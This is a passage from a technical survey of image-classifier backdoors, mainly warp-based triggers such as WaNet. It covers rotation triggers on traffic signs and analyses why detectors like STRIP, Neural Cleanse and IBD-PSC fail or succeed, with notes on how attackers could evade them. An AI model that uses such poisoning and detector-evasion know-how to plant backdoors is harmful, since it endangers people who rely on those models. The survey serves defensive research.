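*Flareon* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2022) also moves pixels but lets training adjust the field. It hides the attack in data augmentation code that someone else uses to train a model. The attacker needs no access to the victim's dataset or network design. The code sometimes warps a training image with a field assigned to its class and leaves the label correct. Strong augmentation makes the object's ordinary features harder to learn, so the network learns to use the field as a shortcut. Applying the "airplane" field to a picture of a ship should then make the network return "airplane".

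Each class has its own warping field, so the attacker can choose any target label when submitting an image. With WaNet, the attacker must choose one target or a fixed rule, such as "the next class", before training. Qin and colleagues report high success rates for any choice of target, and better clean accuracy than attacks that need more control.

Flareon draws a separate random offset for every pixel, so its warping field is not smooth. The offsets come from a beta distribution, which can be narrowed to make the trigger fainter. When the distribution is uniform and at its widest, it matches the jitter in WaNet's noise mode, with offsets of up to about half a pixel. Nguyen and Tran wanted a smooth field so that images would look natural. Qin and colleagues argue that moving pixels is less visible than adding noise even when the field is not smooth, partly because flat areas such as the sky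 hardly change. Their argument compares Flareon with additive noise, so we cannot tell from it whether people would notice Flareon's trigger more or less often than WaNet's.

### Rotation and translation

Nguyen and Tran rejected rotation as a trigger because a tilted camera produces it naturally. Two groups independently used it anyway in 2022, choosing larger rotations than cameras normally produce. Wu, Wang and colleagues note in *Just Rotate it* (2022) that a stop sign at 45 degrees is very rare in ordinary data. An attacker can also rotate the physical sign without calculating a warp. The sign's angle hardly changes as a car approaches, although its apparent size does.

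The rotation attack needs very little poisoned data when it targets only one type of sign. On GTSRB, a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or four rotated stop signs labelled "speed limit 20", caused the model to give that label to 69% of stop signs rotated by 45 degrees. A rate of 0.05% raised this to 90%. When Wu, Wang and colleagues attacked all types of sign, a 3% poisoning rate gave an ASR of 89% at 45 degrees but 72% at 15 degrees. They suggest that 15-degree rotations work less well because some ordinary photographs are already slightly tilted.

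They also rotated a real stop sign outdoors and took 30 photographs at each angle. Their best networks gave the target label to 94–98% of the photographs. For the 15-degree trigger, ASR fell from 66% on digital images to 52% outdoors in the attack on stop signs, and from 72% to 49% in the attack on all signs. This is stronger evidence of a physical threat than WaNet's camera test because the trigger was in the scene, although the outdoor test used only one stop sign.

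In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) add a step similar to WaNet's noise mode. They rotate poisoned images by 16 degrees and give them the target label, and rotate the rest by random angles of up to 10 degrees and keep their correct labels. A second version shifts poisoned images by six pixels and the rest by up to three. Both versions had an ASR above 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, whereas WaNet reached 96.81% and 67.66%. The low GTSRB figure comes from a poison-only version of WaNet at a 5% poisoning rate, half the rate Nguyen and Tran used, so it does not show that rotation would beat the original attack.

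Xu and colleagues then photographed real traffic signs with an iPhone. Every photograph taken at the trigger angle got the target label, and those taken at other angles got their correct labels. Xu and colleagues do not say how many photographs they took.

Unlike WaNet's warp, a sign's rotation by 16 or 45 degrees is easy to see, but people may blame a loose bolt or a crooked camera rather than suspect an attack. Neither group tested this on people. Digital rotation can also leave visible black triangles in the image's corners, which could themselves act as a trigger. Wu, Wang and colleagues avoided them by cropping from a larger original image. Xu and colleagues do not discuss the problem, though their photographs suggest that their network did respond to the rotation itself.

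The obvious defence is to rotate training images at random, but Wu, Wang and colleagues found that it works only over the angles it covers. Random rotations of up to 45 degrees in either direction reduced the ASR of 15-, 30- and 45-degree triggers on GTSRB to below 1%. But they also made a network poisoned with 30-degree images vulnerable between 65 and 80 degrees, with an ASR of about 60% at the worst angle. Rotations of up to 15 degrees increased the ASR of a 45-degree trigger on stop signs from 79% to 86%. Covering the full circle reduced ASR to almost zero at every angle, but such training usually lowers clean accuracy, particularly on traffic signs, where a rotated arrow can mean something else.

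### The warp in newer models

WaNet's original warp is still in use. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) includes it as one of four representative attacks, alongside a patch trigger, a reflection and a change to the image's frequency components. *BadPatches* (2025) adapts it to vision models that divide an image into patches and send them to different specialised subnetworks. One version warps only the 10% of patches that matter most to the model, but the boundaries between warped and unwarped patches could make the trigger easier to see.

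*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tests WaNet on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, after prompt tuning (training a small set of input vectors to adapt the model to a task). The training uses Nguyen and Tran's original probabilities for clean, attack and noise images. On ImageNet, the attack success rate was 96.32% for data seen in tuning and 90.02% for unseen data. Results on other datasets were less consistent. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, the rate was 86.79% for seen data and 44.36% for unseen data.

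CLIP models usually take images of at least 224 by 224 pixels, so the ImageNet result suggests that a warp can work as a trigger in images well above the 64-pixel maximum in Nguyen and Tran's experiments. The result does not show how visible such a warp would be, and bent edges can be easier to notice in a more detailed image.

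## Why do checks on incoming images miss warped ones?

An input-level defence checks each image submitted to a deployed model and blocks those that seem to carry a trigger. Researchers designed the early ones mainly to catch patches, assuming that a trigger overrides everything else in the picture, sits in one small area, or leaves traces that ordinary photographs lack. None of these assumptions holds for WaNet's warp. Several later detectors instead measure how the model's output changes when the defender disturbs the image or the model. They catch most warped images in at least some tests, but they can also block many clean ones.

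### Overlaying clean images

STRIP, a defence from 2019, mixes the incoming image with each of several clean images and runs every mixture through the network. If the incoming image is an ordinary picture of a ship, mixing it with a picture of a dog should produce a low-confidence prediction. If the incoming image carries a patch that forces the label "airplane", the network should predict "airplane" with high confidence whatever the other picture is.

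STRIP measures this confidence by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose there are ten classes. If the network gives 99% to one class and splits the rest equally, the entropy is 0.11 bits. An even split between two classes gives 1 bit, and an even split among all ten gives 3.32 bits, the maximum. STRIP averages the entropy over all the mixtures and flags the image if the average falls below a threshold, which the defender sets using clean images.

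A warp does not survive this treatment well. Suppose the mixture gives equal weight to the warped image and a clean image $c$. If $r$ is the warp's residual, the result is

$$\tfrac12(x + r) + \tfrac12 c = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 c + \tfrac12 r.$$

Mixing halves the strength of WaNet's residual, which was already small. It weakens a patch by the same amount, but a white square at half strength is still a pale square in the same corner.

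The clean image also adds unwarped edges. The table shows the six-pixel row from the earlier example, warped by half a pixel, mixed with a clean row whose edge is in a different place.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warped row | 10 | 10 | 105 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Clean row | 200 | 200 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| STRIP's mixture | 105 | 105 | 57.5 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
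| Mixture if neither row were warped | 105 | 105 | 10 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Mixture if both rows were warped | 105 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 105 | 105 | 105 |

In STRIP's mixture, the third pixel differs from its unwarped value by 47.5, half the original difference of 95. Warping the whole mixture would also have changed the second pixel, but the clean row's edge has not moved, so only some of the mixture's edges fit the warping field. Noise mode probably makes the trigger more fragile here, because it trains the network to return the true label when the displacements do not match the field.

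Nguyen and Tran found that WaNet's entropies covered a similar range to those of a network without a backdoor. They plot the entropies but give no detection rate. Their all-to-all networks also passed, but that result is less informative because those networks must still recognise the object, and an overlay obscures the object whatever the trigger is.

Two other groups measured the failure with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that STRIP's AUROC on WaNet was 0.475 for CIFAR-10 and 0.501 for Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.989 and 0.959 on BadNets patches. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.469 for WaNet on CIFAR-10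 and 0.563 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

Whether STRIP detects a trigger seems to depend more on whether the trigger survives the overlay than on whether it is the same on every image. In Hou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, STRIP scored only 0.453 on a blended trigger, which is the same on every image, and 0.962 on the input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each one. These scores don't fit the common explanation that STRIP works only when every image carries the same trigger pattern. But the importance of surviving the overlay may depend on the dataset, because the order reversed on the ImageNet subset, where STRIP scored 0.799 on the blended trigger and 0.528 on the input-aware attack.

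*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later tested STRIP at a realistic setting, with its threshold set to block 5% of clean validation images. On a 50-layer residual network attacked on ImageNet, STRIP blocked 5.7% of clean test images and reduced WaNet's attack success rate from 99.98% to 79.9%. Blocking images at random at the same rate would have reduced it only to about 94%, so STRIP detected some of the warped images.

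This result is hard to attribute to the warp, however. In the same experiment, STRIP cut the success rate of the blended trigger to 26.5% but left that of BadNets at 95.0%, although patches are the triggers it should handle best. Something other than the trigger's shape must have influenced the outcome, perhaps how the overlay affects a small patch in a large picture. Lee and colleagues also tried a detector that scores unusual internal activations. At a similar false-alarm rate (4.2%), it left WaNet with a success rate of 92.3%, about what random blocking would achieve.

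### Looking for the region responsible

Other checks try to locate the trigger using Grad-CAM, a technique that produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that contributed most to a label. It uses the network's feature maps, which are grids of activations from a late layer. If $y_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $A^k$ is feature map $k$, with $Z$ positions, the heatmap is

$$L_c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

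A feature map gets a large weight $\alpha_k$ if increasing its activations would raise the class score. When a patch determines the label, the heatmap usually has a bright spot over the patch.

SentiNet cuts out the bright region of the heatmap from the image and pastes it onto clean images. If the clean images then get the same label as the original, the region probably contains a trigger. Februus removes the region and fills the gap with plausible content so the network can classify the rest. NEO uses no heatmap. It covers random areas of the image with the image's dominant colour and checks whether the label changes.

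All three checks work only if the trigger fits in a small region. The difference between a WaNet image and its clean original is roughly the image gradient times the displacement, so it appears along edges all over the picture. When SentiNet pastes one piece of a warped image onto a clean one, most of the result is unwarped, and when Februus repaints one piece, the rest of the image stays warped. A region large enough to contain the whole trigger would also contain the whole object.

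Heatmaps of the image regions a network uses don't look suspicious either. In the few examples Nguyen and Tran show, the heatmaps for warped images resemble those from a network without a backdoor. The strongest edges in a picture often belong to its main object, so heatmaps may well highlight the same places whether a network uses bent edges or the object's shape. Nguyen and Tran did not run SentiNet or Februus, so they don't report how often either one fails.

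In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) compare the requirements of different detectors. They list SentiNet as suitable only for universal triggers (the same pattern on every image) and note that NEO does not work on triggers spread across the picture. SentiNet also needs access to the model's internals, so customers who can only submit images and see the model's predictions cannot use it.

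### Looking for traces in the frequencies

Any image can be broken down into waves of different frequencies. Broad areas of light and shade correspond to low frequencies, and sharp edges and fine texture to high ones. Pasting a patch or adding noise tends to leave unusual high-frequency content. The frequency detector that Guo and colleagues tested is a separate classifier that is trained to recognise such artefacts and does not use the suspect model.

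Warping has the opposite effect because bilinear interpolation averages neighbouring pixels. In one dimension, shifting a wave by a fraction $a$ of a pixel multiplies its height by

$$G(\omega) = \sqrt{1 - 2a(1-a)(1-\cos\omega)},$$

where $\omega$ is the wave's frequency in radians per pixel. With WaNet's average displacement of 0.24 pixels, a wave that repeats every two pixels keeps only 52% of its height, while one that repeats every eight pixels keeps about 95%. The warp thus removes some of the fine detail and adds little that a detector could recognise as foreign.

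The results fit this explanation. On WaNet, the frequency detector's AUROC was 0.461 for CIFAR-10 and 0.428 for Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.891 and 0.864 on BadNets. A score below 0.5 means that warped images tended to look slightly less suspicious than clean ones. Guo and colleagues included copies of both clean and triggered images with added random noise, which may have made the test a little unfair because noise has high frequencies of its own. But the detector still worked well on BadNets, which uses a patch as its trigger, despite the added noise.

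Liu and colleagues list frequency detection as suitable for invisible and sample-specific triggers, which seem to include WaNet's. But their list reflects design assumptions, and Guo and colleagues' measurements are better evidence. A defender could train a detector to treat missing detail as suspicious, but it would probably also flag photographs that are slightly out of focus.

### Detectors that do catch the warp

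The next table gives AUROC on WaNet for the detectors that Guo et al. and Hou et al. compared. ShrinkPad and DeepSweep transform the image before classifying it, and the last three detectors test how stable the label is.

| Detector | Guo and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Guo and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | Hou and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Hou and colleagues, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.475 | 0.501 | 0.469 | 0.563 |
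| Frequency | 0.461 | 0.428 | – | – |
| ShrinkPad | 0.531 | 0.498 | – | – |
| DeepSweep | 0.506 | 0.503 | – | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.925 | 0.946 | 0.672 | 0.563 |
| TeCo | – | – | 0.923 | 0.903 |
| IBD-PSC | – | – | 0.984 | 0.967 |

SCALE-UP, Guo and colleagues' own method, makes brighter copies of the image by multiplying every pixel value by, for example, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and capping the result at the maximum. It then counts how many copies keep the original label:

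$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \mathbb{1}\{C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\},$$

where $S$ is the set of multipliers and $C$ returns the network's label. The defender flags images with a high score. The method needs only labels, so it works on a remote model, and a few clean images per class can be used to correct for classes whose labels are unusually stable. The table gives the results with this correction.

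Multiplying an image's pixel values does not disturb a warp the way an overlay does. Tripling a warped image gives the same picture as warping a tripled one, as long as no pixel exceeds the cap of 255. In the six-pixel row, tripling raises the third pixel from 105 to the cap in the warped version and from 10 to 30 in the unwarped one, so the residual grows from 95 to 225. In bright areas, however, the cap erases the trigger. Tripling turns every value above 85 white, so any edge between two such values disappears. At a multiplier of 11, every value above 23 turns white.

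This may be part of why the two groups disagree about SCALE-UP. Hou and colleagues attribute its failures to the cap, which can destroy a trigger in bright areas and leave clean black-and-white images almost unchanged. But Guo and colleagues used the same cap, and SCALE-UP did well in their experiments. The groups also trained their networks differently, with Guo and colleagues using no data augmentation for WaNet and Hou and colleagues using random crops and flips. Hou and colleagues' scores for STRIP and SCALE-UP on the ImageNet subset are identical on two measures, so one set may be a copying error. Their CIFAR-10 figure of 0.672 is not affected.

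In their mathematical argument for SCALE-UP, Guo and colleagues assume that the trigger is a patch or a blend and that there are about as many poisoned training images as clean ones. Neither assumption holds for WaNet, so the argument doesn't show whether SCALE-UP detects it. They also warn that the method may do much worse on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB, and when the attack success rate is low, which some attackers arrange deliberately.

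TeCo, a method by Liu and colleagues, applies 15 common types of corruption to each image, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. For each type, it records the lowest level at which the classifier's label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. It then flags the image if the standard deviation of these 15 numbers is large.

Suppose there were only five types of corruption. A clean image might change label at levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2, which have a standard deviation of 0.63. A triggered image might give 1, 1, 6, 6 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2.45, because some corruptions break the trigger immediately and others leave it intact. A warp could plausibly behave this way, since changing the brightness leaves the edges where they are, while heavy noise or pixelation hides shifts of a quarter of a pixel. Elastic distortion, one of the standard corruptions,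 would interfere with the warping field directly.

In Hou and colleagues' tests, TeCo reached an AUROC of 0.923 on CIFAR-10, 0.954 on GTSRB and 0.903 on the ImageNet subset. It needs neither clean images nor access to the model's internals. Its main drawback is that checking one image can take 75 extra classifications.

IBD-PSC, Hou and colleagues' own method, leaves the image alone and changes the model. Most modern image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise the activations and then rescale them:

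$$b = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $a$ is an activation, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in training. IBD-PSC makes five copies of the model and multiplies $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 in the last few layers of each, adding one more layer with each copy. To set the number of layers for the first copy, it amplifies more layers until the model misclassifies over 60% of a small set of clean images. For each incoming image, it averages the probability that the five copies give to the label predicted by the original model, and flags the image if the average is above 0.9.

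In a backdoored network, amplification usually changes the predicted label of a clean image but not that of a triggered one. Using 100 clean images and the same settings throughout, IBD-PSC had an AUROC between 0.967 and 0.986 against WaNet on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and the ImageNet subset. The AUROC stayed above 0.98 when the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 was reduced to 2%. The defender needs the model's weights, so someone who can only query the model cannot use this method.

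Hou and colleagues also prove that a suitable amplification exists for every backdoored model, assuming that the trigger changes the image very little. Its total size (the square root of the summed squared changes) must be far below 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. WaNet probably doesn't satisfy this assumption, although they say it does. An average displacement changes the edge in the six-pixel row by 46 out of 255, or 0.18. Thirty such edge pixels in three colour channels give a total of about 1.7. The case for using IBD-PSC against warps therefore depends on the experiments.

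### Which clean images do these detectors block?

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Hou and colleagues measured the percentage of clean CIFAR-10 images that each detector blocked, listing the target class separately.

| Detector and attack | Clean images of the target class | Benign classes |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP, BadNets | 72.74 | 29.00 |
| SCALE-UP, WaNet | 76.70 | 28.11 |
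| IBD-PSC, BadNets | 0.20 | 1.88 |
| IBD-PSC, WaNet | 69.20 | 8.16 |

If WaNet's target label is "airplane", IBD-PSC blocks more than two-thirds of clean airplane images. Over all ten classes, it blocks between 8% and 14% of clean images, depending on whether the "benign" figure includes the target class. Hou and colleagues write that the method separates clean from poisoned images even within the target class. Their figures support this for BadNets but not for WaNet.

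Hou and colleagues' own theory suggests a reason, because it predicts that sufficiently large activations push any image towards the target label. If that label is "airplane", a clean ship's label changes, but a clean airplane and a warped ship are already labelled "airplane" and stay that way. Networks with WaNet backdoors seem especially prone to this. When Hou and colleagues multiplied the parameters of the 15th normalisation layer by five, the WaNet network labelled 99.32% of clean CIFAR-10 images as the target class. The BadNets figure was 11.37%, only slightly above the 10% of images that belong to that class. A warped image may therefore keep its label partly because the altered network gives that label to nearly every image.

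SCALE-UP may benefit from the same tendency. Guo and colleagues mention that attacks such as WaNet can make CIFAR-10 networks sensitive to noisy or unusual inputs, and an almost white picture is unusual. If the network labels such pictures "airplane", the brightened copies of a warped ship will keep their label even if none of the warp is left.

If a defender knew that the target label was "airplane", they could block every image that the network gave that label. On CIFAR-10, this simple rule would stop almost every successful attack but also block about 10% of clean images, giving an AUROC of about 0.95. In the table, TeCo and SCALE-UP score slightly below that, and IBD-PSC slightly above. The detectors are still useful because a real defender doesn't know the target label. But in an all-to-one attack, a detector can get a high score largely by identifying the target label, even if it can't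 tell a warped ship from a real airplane.

An attacker who knows about IBD-PSC can also weaken it. Hou and colleagues trained networks to classify clean images correctly even after amplification, which removes the difference that the method measures. The AUROC fell as low as 0.819 for WaNet but stayed at 0.979 or higher for BadNets and a rotation trigger. They think the method still worked this well because the defender chooses which layers to amplify by testing the finished model, so these usually differ from the layers the attacker prepared for.

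### Transforming every image

A defender can also slightly alter every incoming image to try to break any trigger, without checking which ones carry one. This avoids blocking any images, but it may lower accuracy on clean images.

Resizing seems unlikely to disrupt a warp much. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size at a random position. If it reduces a 32-pixel image to 28 pixels, WaNet's average displacement falls only from 0.24 to 0.21 pixels. Moving the result by a pixel or two also makes little difference, because the warping field changes slowly across the image. In Guo and colleagues' tests, ShrinkPad's AUROC on WaNet was close to 0.5 on both datasets. ShrinkPad can also miss patches that the attacker has trained to withstand such transformations. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was only 0.631 for these patches, compared with 0.951 for ordinary BadNets patches.

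These scores do not show whether a transformation disabled the trigger. An AUROC of 0.5 could mean that warped images kept their target label after resizing, or that clean and warped images lost their labels equally often. The same is true for DeepSweep, which Guo and colleagues ran as a series of image transformations without its usual retraining step. Judging how well a transformation works as a repair would require the ASR and clean accuracy after applying it.

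Blurring spreads the residual out but does not remove it. Averaging each pixel of the six-pixel row with its two neighbours gives the following:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, blurred | 10 | 10 | 73.3 | 136.7 | 200 | 200 |
| Warped, blurred | 10 | 41.7 | 105 | 168.3 | 200 | 200 |
| Residual | 0 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 0 | 0 |

The residual still adds up to 95, but its peak is a third as high. Whether a network responds to this weaker signal depends on its training. Blurring and JPEG compression don't disable every backdoor. Lee and colleagues found that their two triggers kept success rates above 99% after either treatment, though they did not test WaNet this way. Nguyen and Tran's phone test is the closest evidence for a warp, because photographing a screen normally involves some blur, resampling and compression. Clean accuracy stayed high in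 that test, but the trigger nearly always survived, so disturbances of this size do not stop the attack.

Stronger random noise may break the trigger. Guo and colleagues found that only BadNets and the patches trained to withstand transformations were robust to noise, among the attacks they studied. But when they replaced SCALE-UP's brightening with increasing amounts of noise, the AUROC on WaNet was between 0.43 and 0.54. Warped images changed label at about the same rate as clean ones, which suggests that noise strong enough to disable the warp would also cause the model to misclassify many clean images.

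Random re-warping looks more promising, and the reason lies in WaNet's own training. Suppose the defender moves each sampling point of an incoming image by a small random offset $J(u)$. If the image already carries the warp $M$, the result at position $u$ is

$$x\big(u + J(u) + M(u + J(u))\big) \approx x\big(u + M(u) + J(u)\big),$$

because $M$ hardly changes over a fraction of a pixel. Apart from the extra blur of interpolating twice, this is the same as a noise-mode image, which the network has learned to label correctly. Noise accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.6 percentage points below clean accuracy. With offsets as large as those in training (up to about half a pixel), re-warping might therefore remove most of WaNet's effect for a loss of around one percentage point of clean accuracy. The defender could also use it as a detector by flagging images whose label changes after re-warping.

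Nguyen and Tran measured noise accuracy to show that the backdoor responds only to the right warp, and did not test re-warping as a defence. The extra blur from re-warping could reduce accuracy more than their figures suggest. The network was also never trained on clean images with jitter alone, although it probably classifies them about as well. A bigger weakness is that the defence depends on the attacker using noise mode. An attacker who expected re-warping could give some jittered images the target label in training, or leave out noise mode. Without noise mode, the network would be more likely to rely on pixel-level artefacts, which make a backdoor easier to find by examining the model.

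## Why does searching a model for its trigger fail on warps, and what finds them?

A defender who has a model's weights can look for a backdoor before anybody submits a triggered image. The usual method is trigger inversion, in which an optimiser searches, label by label, for a small change that makes the network give that label to almost any image. In a network without a backdoor, all labels should be about equally hard to force. After an all-to-one attack, the target label should be much easier to force than the rest.

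The optimiser can find only the kinds of change the defender allows it to try. Neural Cleanse, the 2019 method that started this line of work, tries only patches and misses WaNet. Later methods search among the network's internal activations, allow faint changes to the whole image, or skip the search and examine the weights.

### Finding the smallest patch

In Neural Cleanse, a candidate trigger consists of a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$, which turn an image $x$ into

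$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p.$$

Each mask value lies between 0 and 1. Where it is 0, the pixel keeps its value, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. For each label $t$, the optimiser looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i'),t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are clean images, and $\ell$ is a loss that is small when the network returns $t$. The mask's size, $\lVert m\rVert_1$, is the sum of its values, which is roughly the number of pixels it covers. Without this second term, the optimiser could cover the whole image with a picture of an airplane and get the label "airplane" from any network. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, so that the mask shrinks while the patch still works on nearly every image.

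The search produces one mask per label. To decide whether one of them is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index:

$$\text{index}(t)=\frac{\lvert s_t-\operatorname{median}(s)\rvert}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}},$$

where $s_t$ is the size of the mask for label $t$ and MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. A label counts as suspicious if its mask is below the median and its index is above 2.

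Suppose a network has ten labels, with masks of sizes 20, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median is 69. The distances from it, in increasing order, are 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 9, 11 and 49, so the MAD is 6.5 and the denominator is about 9.6. The smallest mask is 49 below the median, which gives an index of about 5.1, and Neural Cleanse flags the network. If that mask were 58 instead of 20, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the index would be only about 1.1. With the other nine masks fixed, Neural Cleanse flags the network only if the tenth is smaller than about 50.

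Using medians limits the outlier's effect on the measure used to detect it. In the first list, the mask of size 20 pulls the mean down to 65 and inflates the standard deviation to 16.2, so it would be only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean.

A threshold of 2 is not very strict for a network with many labels. If mask sizes in a clean network followed a bell curve, each label would have about a 2.3% chance of falling below the threshold. At least one label would fall below it in about 21% of clean networks with ten labels and 63% of those with GTSRB's 43 labels. These figures are rough because real mask sizes may not follow a bell curve, but one flagged label is a reason to look further, not proof of a backdoor.

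### Why a patch cannot imitate a warp

The six-pixel rows from earlier show that no mask and pattern can reproduce even a simple half-pixel shift. The table lists the third pixel of three different rows.

| Row | Third pixel before the warp | After the warp |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 200, 200, 200 | 10 | 105 |
| 200, 200, 200, 10, 10, 10 | 200 | 105 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |

A patch that handles the first two rows must turn both 10 and 200 into 105. It can do that only if the mask is 1 and the pattern is 105, which overwrites the pixel completely. The same patch also turns the third row's 10 into 105, although the warp leaves that pixel unchanged.

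A patch changes each pixel based only on that pixel's old value, while a warp also uses the neighbouring pixels. A search for a patch therefore can't reproduce a warp at even a single pixel, so enlarging the mask doesn't help.

Nguyen and Tran ran Neural Cleanse on their WaNet networks with the usual threshold of 2, and the networks passed on all four datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their anomaly index was lower than that of the clean networks. The all-to-all versions also passed, but that is little evidence about warping, because Neural Cleanse searches for a single label that it can force on images from every class, and an all-to-all attack creates no such label, whatever trigger it uses.

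### Without noise mode, Neural Cleanse caught it

Neural Cleanse doesn't need to reproduce the attacker's trigger, because it can detect a backdoor by finding any small patch that forces the target label. The argument about patches therefore explains less than it seems to. Nguyen and Tran found such patches when they left out noise mode, the part of training in which jittered warps keep their correct labels. Clean accuracy and attack success were about the same as with noise mode, but Neural Cleanse detected the backdoors.

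The patterns the optimiser found suggest why. For the label "airplane" on CIFAR-10, the clean network's pattern was airplane-like and large enough to overwrite whatever the image showed. The pattern for the network trained without noise mode was much smaller, with only scattered points. With noise mode, the pattern was large again, like the clean network's. Nguyen and Tran saw similar differences on MNIST and GTSRB, and with a second target label. They left CelebA out of this comparison because even the clean networks' patterns were too small and sparse to interpret.

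Scattered points cannot bend an image, so the network must have learned some cue that a few altered pixels could imitate. Nguyen and Tran call these cues pixel-wise artefacts. Blur from interpolation may contribute, but it does not easily explain the cue on its own, since isolated points usually add contrast. The fixed warping field may also matter, because it gives each position the same fractional offset in every image, so interpolation always blurs some positions more than others. A network could learn to rely on a few of those positions.

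WaNet's warp alone did not defeat Neural Cleanse; the attack also needed training with noise images. A WaNet network trained without those images is easier to detect, so a detector that catches one may still miss the full attack.

### Searching among the activations

Unlike a patch, a warp does not set certain pixels to fixed values. But a network with an all-to-one backdoor gives every warped image the same label, so the images' activations must have something in common at some layer. FeatureRE, the 2022 defence whose code includes a WaNet training script, looks for this common feature in the activations.

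Let $f_1$ be the network's earlier layers and $f_2$ the rest, so that $f(x)=f_2(f_1(x))$. FeatureRE rests on the assumption that a backdoor holds a small group of activations at nearly constant values, whatever the image shows. In simplified form, its objective for label $t$ is

$$\min_{F,m}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell\Big(f_2\big((1-m)\odot f_1(x_i)+m\odot \bar a\big),\,t\Big),\qquad \bar a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_1\big(F(x_i)\big).$$

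The expression inside $f_2$ has the same form as Neural Cleanse's patch, but it replaces activations covered by the mask $m$ instead of pixels. $F$ is a small network that alters images. It can use neighbouring pixels when it changes one, so it can move an edge as well as add content. The search also has three constraints: $F(x)$ must stay close to $x$, the mask must cover few activations, and the masked activations must vary little from one altered image to the next.

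UNICORN, a 2023 method from the same group, lets the optimiser choose where to apply the patch:

$$x'=\psi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\psi(x)+m\odot p\big).$$

Here $\psi$ is a learned transformation that can be reversed, at least approximately. If $\psi$ leaves the image unchanged, the method is the same as Neural Cleanse. If $\psi$ mixes neighbouring pixels, a fixed change in the transformed space can alter each image's pixels differently, as a warp does.

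BTI-DBF, from 2024, approaches the problem from the other side by first finding the activations that the network needs for its ordinary work. The optimiser looks for a mask that minimises

$$\sum_i\Big[\ell\big(f_2(m\odot f_1(x_i)),y_i\big)-\ell\big(f_2((1-m)\odot f_1(x_i)),y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label. The first term keeps the network accurate when only the masked activations reach its later layers. The second makes it inaccurate when only the others do. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter images slightly, keeping the first group of activations the same while changing the second as much as possible. If the network has a backdoor, those changes should activate it. The defender doesn't have to guess the target label in advance, which saves a separate search for every class.

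BAN, also from 2024, disturbs the weights as well. Its optimiser finds small relative changes $\delta$ to the weights $w$ that do the most damage to clean classification:

$$\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell\big(f_{(1+\delta)w}(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

In a backdoored network, the resulting mistakes should concentrate on the target label, because training has made that label easy to reach. BAN then separates the activations with a mask, much as BTI-DBF does, but penalises large masks. BAN's designers objected that BTI-DBF relied too heavily on backdoor activations standing out from ordinary ones.

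When Hou and colleagues amplified the weights of a WaNet network, it gave the target label to nearly every clean image, which suggests that this idea suits WaNet. However, they did not test BAN itself, because they scaled the weights instead of looking for the most damaging change.

All these methods require a choice about how much freedom to give the optimiser. Too little excludes warps from the search, while too much lets it find a "trigger" for every label, because even clean networks have universal adversarial perturbations, faint patterns that cause mistakes on most images though nobody trained them in. *CLIP-Inspector* notes that inversion methods can settle on such patterns and raise false alarms. The limits on how far $F(x)$ may differ from $x$, or how many activations a mask may cover, therefore matter as much to these detectors as the space they search.

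A narrower way to include warps would be to search for the warping field itself. With the notation from WaNet's own recipe, the objective for label $t$ could be

$$\min_P\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell\Big(f\big(W(x_i,\phi(\uparrow P))\big),\,t\Big)+\lambda\operatorname{mean}|P|.$$

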